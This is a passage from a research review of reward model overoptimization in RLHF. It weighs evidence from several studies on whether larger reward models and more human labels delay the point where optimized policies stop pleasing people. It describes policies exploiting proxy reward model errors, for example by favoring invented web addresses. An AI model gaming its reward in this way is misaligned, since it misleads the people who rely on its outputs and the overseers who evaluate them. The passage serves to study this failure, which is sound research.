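Taken alone, the *AlpacaFarm* results suggest that deterministic gold labels hide overoptimization and could mislead a researcher about which optimizer to use. Best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO with plain GPT-4 labels, but PPO had the higher win rate, 55.1% to 50.7%, with human labels and human judges.

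But Gao and colleagues used deterministic labels and found overoptimization under both optimizers. They trained their main proxies on 90,000 comparisons, nine times as many as in *AlpacaFarm*, and found that more comparisons reduce overoptimization, so *AlpacaFarm*'s proxy, trained on 10,000, should have been easier to exploit.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. The reward models in *AlpacaFarm* had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest proxy Gao and colleagues used, so their peaks may have come later. Gao and colleagues also searched further, continuing best-of-n to n = 60,000 and running most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, whereas Dubois and colleagues used a penalty and report best-of-n results up to n = 1,024. Coste and colleagues also had trouble seeing the decline with exact labels at the values of n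 they could run. In all three studies, label noise may only make the decline appear earlier than it would with exact labels.

The choice of measure may also matter, since Gao and colleagues averaged gold scores while Dubois and colleagues counted wins. Suppose a policy's responses are exactly as good as the reference responses, and further optimization raises the gold scores of 95 out of 100 responses by 0.1 points but lowers the other five by 4 points each. The average score falls by about 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 95 improvements add 2.4 percentage points to the win rate and the five declines subtract 2.4, so the win rate doesn't change. Overoptimization that badly damages a few responses would therefore lower average gold scores long before it lowered win rates.

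No one has run the experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, a flat or rising curve under exact labels is weak evidence that a policy is safe to optimize further with human labels, because the curve may peak earlier with human labels.

### Larger reward models predict people better

Larger reward models are more accurate on human labels in every study that varied size within one family. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.8% per doubling of model size on Reddit summaries, and the gain was similar when they applied the same reward models to unfamiliar text, summaries of news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers on 62.4% of these comparisons and the 6.7-billion-parameter model on 66.5%, or about 1.7 points more per doubling. The larger model was also better at recognizing small improvements that people had made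 to a summary, choosing the edited version 82.8% of the time compared with 79.4% for the smaller one.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports on reward models of seven sizes trained at Anthropic, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of size. The trend was more regular for models trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for models trained on both. It was less regular on the summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues.

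*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports how often reward models agreed with people on a private test set. A Qwen3 reward model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion agreed 75.6%.

Disagreement between people limits how far this trend can go. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was already approaching the accuracy of a single human labeler.

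Better accuracy doesn't show that a larger reward model trains a policy people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the reference summaries 61% of the time, and those from their 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 70% of the time. But each policy was trained with a reward model of the same size, so either the larger policy or the larger reward model could have caused the improvement.

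### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues started every run from the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B, and changed only the reward model. They sampled 16 responses from Llama to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them with nine public reward models. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a policy on each of the nine resulting datasets.

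The researchers put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers to their own questions. Over six days in September 2024 they collected 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified Llama models, and converted the votes into Arena Scores, which work like Elo ratings.

Three developers contributed both a smaller and a larger reward model.

| Series | Smaller reward model | Arena Score of its policy (95% interval) | Larger reward model | Arena Score of its policy (95% interval) |
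|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 8B | 1209 (1199 to 1219) | 70B | 1216 (1206 to 1226) |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 1204 (1194 to 1212) | 20B | 1173 (1163 to 1182) |
| Skywork | 8B | 1176 (1166 to 1185) | 27B | 1173 (1163 to 1182) |

The larger Athene model did slightly better, the two Skywork models were about equal, and the larger InternLM2 model did clearly worse. The 31-point difference between the InternLM2 policies means that voters would choose the smaller model's policy about 54% of the time. The largest reward model, Nemotron with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring of the nine policies. It scored 1172, below the 1178 of the Llama model that all nine started from.

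These votes are evidence against using size to choose between public reward models. They don't refute the synthetic finding, because the models also differed in other ways. The two Skywork models, for example, start from different model families, Llama and Gemma. Gao and colleagues compared proxies that shared an architecture and a set of labels, and nobody has repeated that comparison with people as judges.

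Frick and colleagues mainly wanted to know which tests of a reward model predict the votes. The best predictor was accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Reward models did better if they were accurate even on their weakest category of prompts. Using scores near the bottom of each model's range raised the correlation with Arena Scores to 0.80. Scores on RewardBench, the older public test, correlated negatively with the votes.

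The researchers report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their test and the votes. With nine reward models, a 95% interval around that runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the best measure's correlation is probably overstated. Still, this is the most direct evidence that static accuracy on human labels helps predict what people will think of the trained policy.

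The experiment can't show whether approval would rise and then fall as optimization increases, because each policy was trained only once with DPO, on a fixed set of responses. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, but without results from less optimization, we can't tell whether they improved and then declined or never improved. The researchers also warn that methods that generate new responses during training may overoptimize more.

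### More labels, but not only more labels

Accuracy on human labels rises with the number of comparisons, but each additional label helps less. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1%. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore takes four times as many new labels as going from 8,000 to 16,000, for about the same gain. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

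This agrees with the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found with gold labels, but it can't confirm their formula. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, three successive doublings raise √log M by 0.113, 0.109 and 0.106. Distinguishing these from equal steps would require extremely precise accuracy measurements. Accuracy also differs from the quantity their formula describes, which is the peak quality of an optimized policy.

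Their theory also suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many labels would justify about 2.3 more nats. If this holds for human labels, human approval should peak at a higher KL divergence when the reward model is trained on more comparisons, but no one has measured this with human judges.

The closest evidence from human judgments is about which responses people label. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week, using new comparisons of responses from the latest policies. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies to those trained only on the earlier data. The updated dataset had 22,000 more comparisons, but the researchers report that a controlled experiment with the same amount of data in both conditions supported their conclusion.

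Synthetic sweeps that vary only the number of labels miss this effect. Aouad and colleagues drew every training response from the same fixed policy, so the extra labels never covered the unusual responses that optimization produces.

Better selection of labels may also matter more than reward model size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a new 4-billion-parameter reward model on a curated mixture of comparisons. A policy trained with reinforcement learning against this model averaged 38.2 across benchmarks, while one trained against an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 34.4. These scores come from automatic benchmarks, so they don't show which policy people would prefer.

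### Does a larger reward model delay the fall?

Bai and colleagues designed a test of overoptimization that uses reward models trained on human labels, rather than people, to judge a policy's responses. They split about 140,000 human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one, the training model, and scored the responses with the other, the test model. If a policy exploits errors that only the training model makes, the training model's score rises above the test model's.

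The two models' scores agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the training model scored the policy higher than the test model did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, as they were with synthetic labels. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as gold scores do early on.

The test model is still a reward model, so comparing the two models' scores can expose only errors they don't share. Both learned from the same group of workers, and at one stage about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers observed that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Both halves of the data would contain this preference, so both reward models could learn it. A policy that invented more web addresses would then score higher on both, and comparing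 the scores wouldn't expose the error.

Pretraining can add further shared errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models from the same pretraining run, so the split test probably understates overoptimization. It could also mislead about the effect of reward model size if larger models agree partly because they share more mistakes.

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) applies a similar test to two reward models trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. Under best-of-n, the scores of two ordinary reward models differed from each other considerably more than the scores of two models that used features extracted by a language model. As in the work of Bai and colleagues, the final judge was a model rather than a person.

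Stiennon and colleagues came closer to testing the trends with human labels. They had labelers judge best-of-n summaries selected by their main reward models and by an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 75% as much data. In the main text, they compare the resulting curves with the one for ROUGE, which peaked sooner and at a much lower level than any of the reward models. They don't use the curves there to examine whether a larger reward model or more training data delays the peak.

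The data comparison was unlikely to detect a delay even if one existed. Under the theory of Aouad and colleagues, having 75% as many comparisons should move the appropriate stopping point by only about 0.3 nats. With few human judgments at each value of n, a shift that small would be indistinguishable from noise.

### The experiment that is still missing

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues listed human preferences among the directions they had not tested, and that gap still seems to be open. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varied reward model size or the number of human labels and then had people judge the optimized policies.

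Raychev and colleagues had much of the material needed to test whether the trends hold with human labels. Their pairs of Reddit stories, filtered for factors such as length and posting time, come with readers' votes, but only the gold model was trained directly on those votes. Training a second set of proxies on the votes would show how much the source of the labels changes the trend with size. Votes are only an indirect sign of preference, though, since readers didn't compare the two stories side by side. The test would also need people to judge the stories the policies write.

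In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to evaluate a policy on 805 instructions, or about 30 cents per judgment. At that rate, the 400,000 judgments in the modest scaling study described earlier would cost roughly $120,000, and labeling 90,000 training comparisons would add about $27,000. A narrower study of whether size delays the fall, with two reward models at six levels of optimization, could use 60,000 judgments and cost about $18,000.
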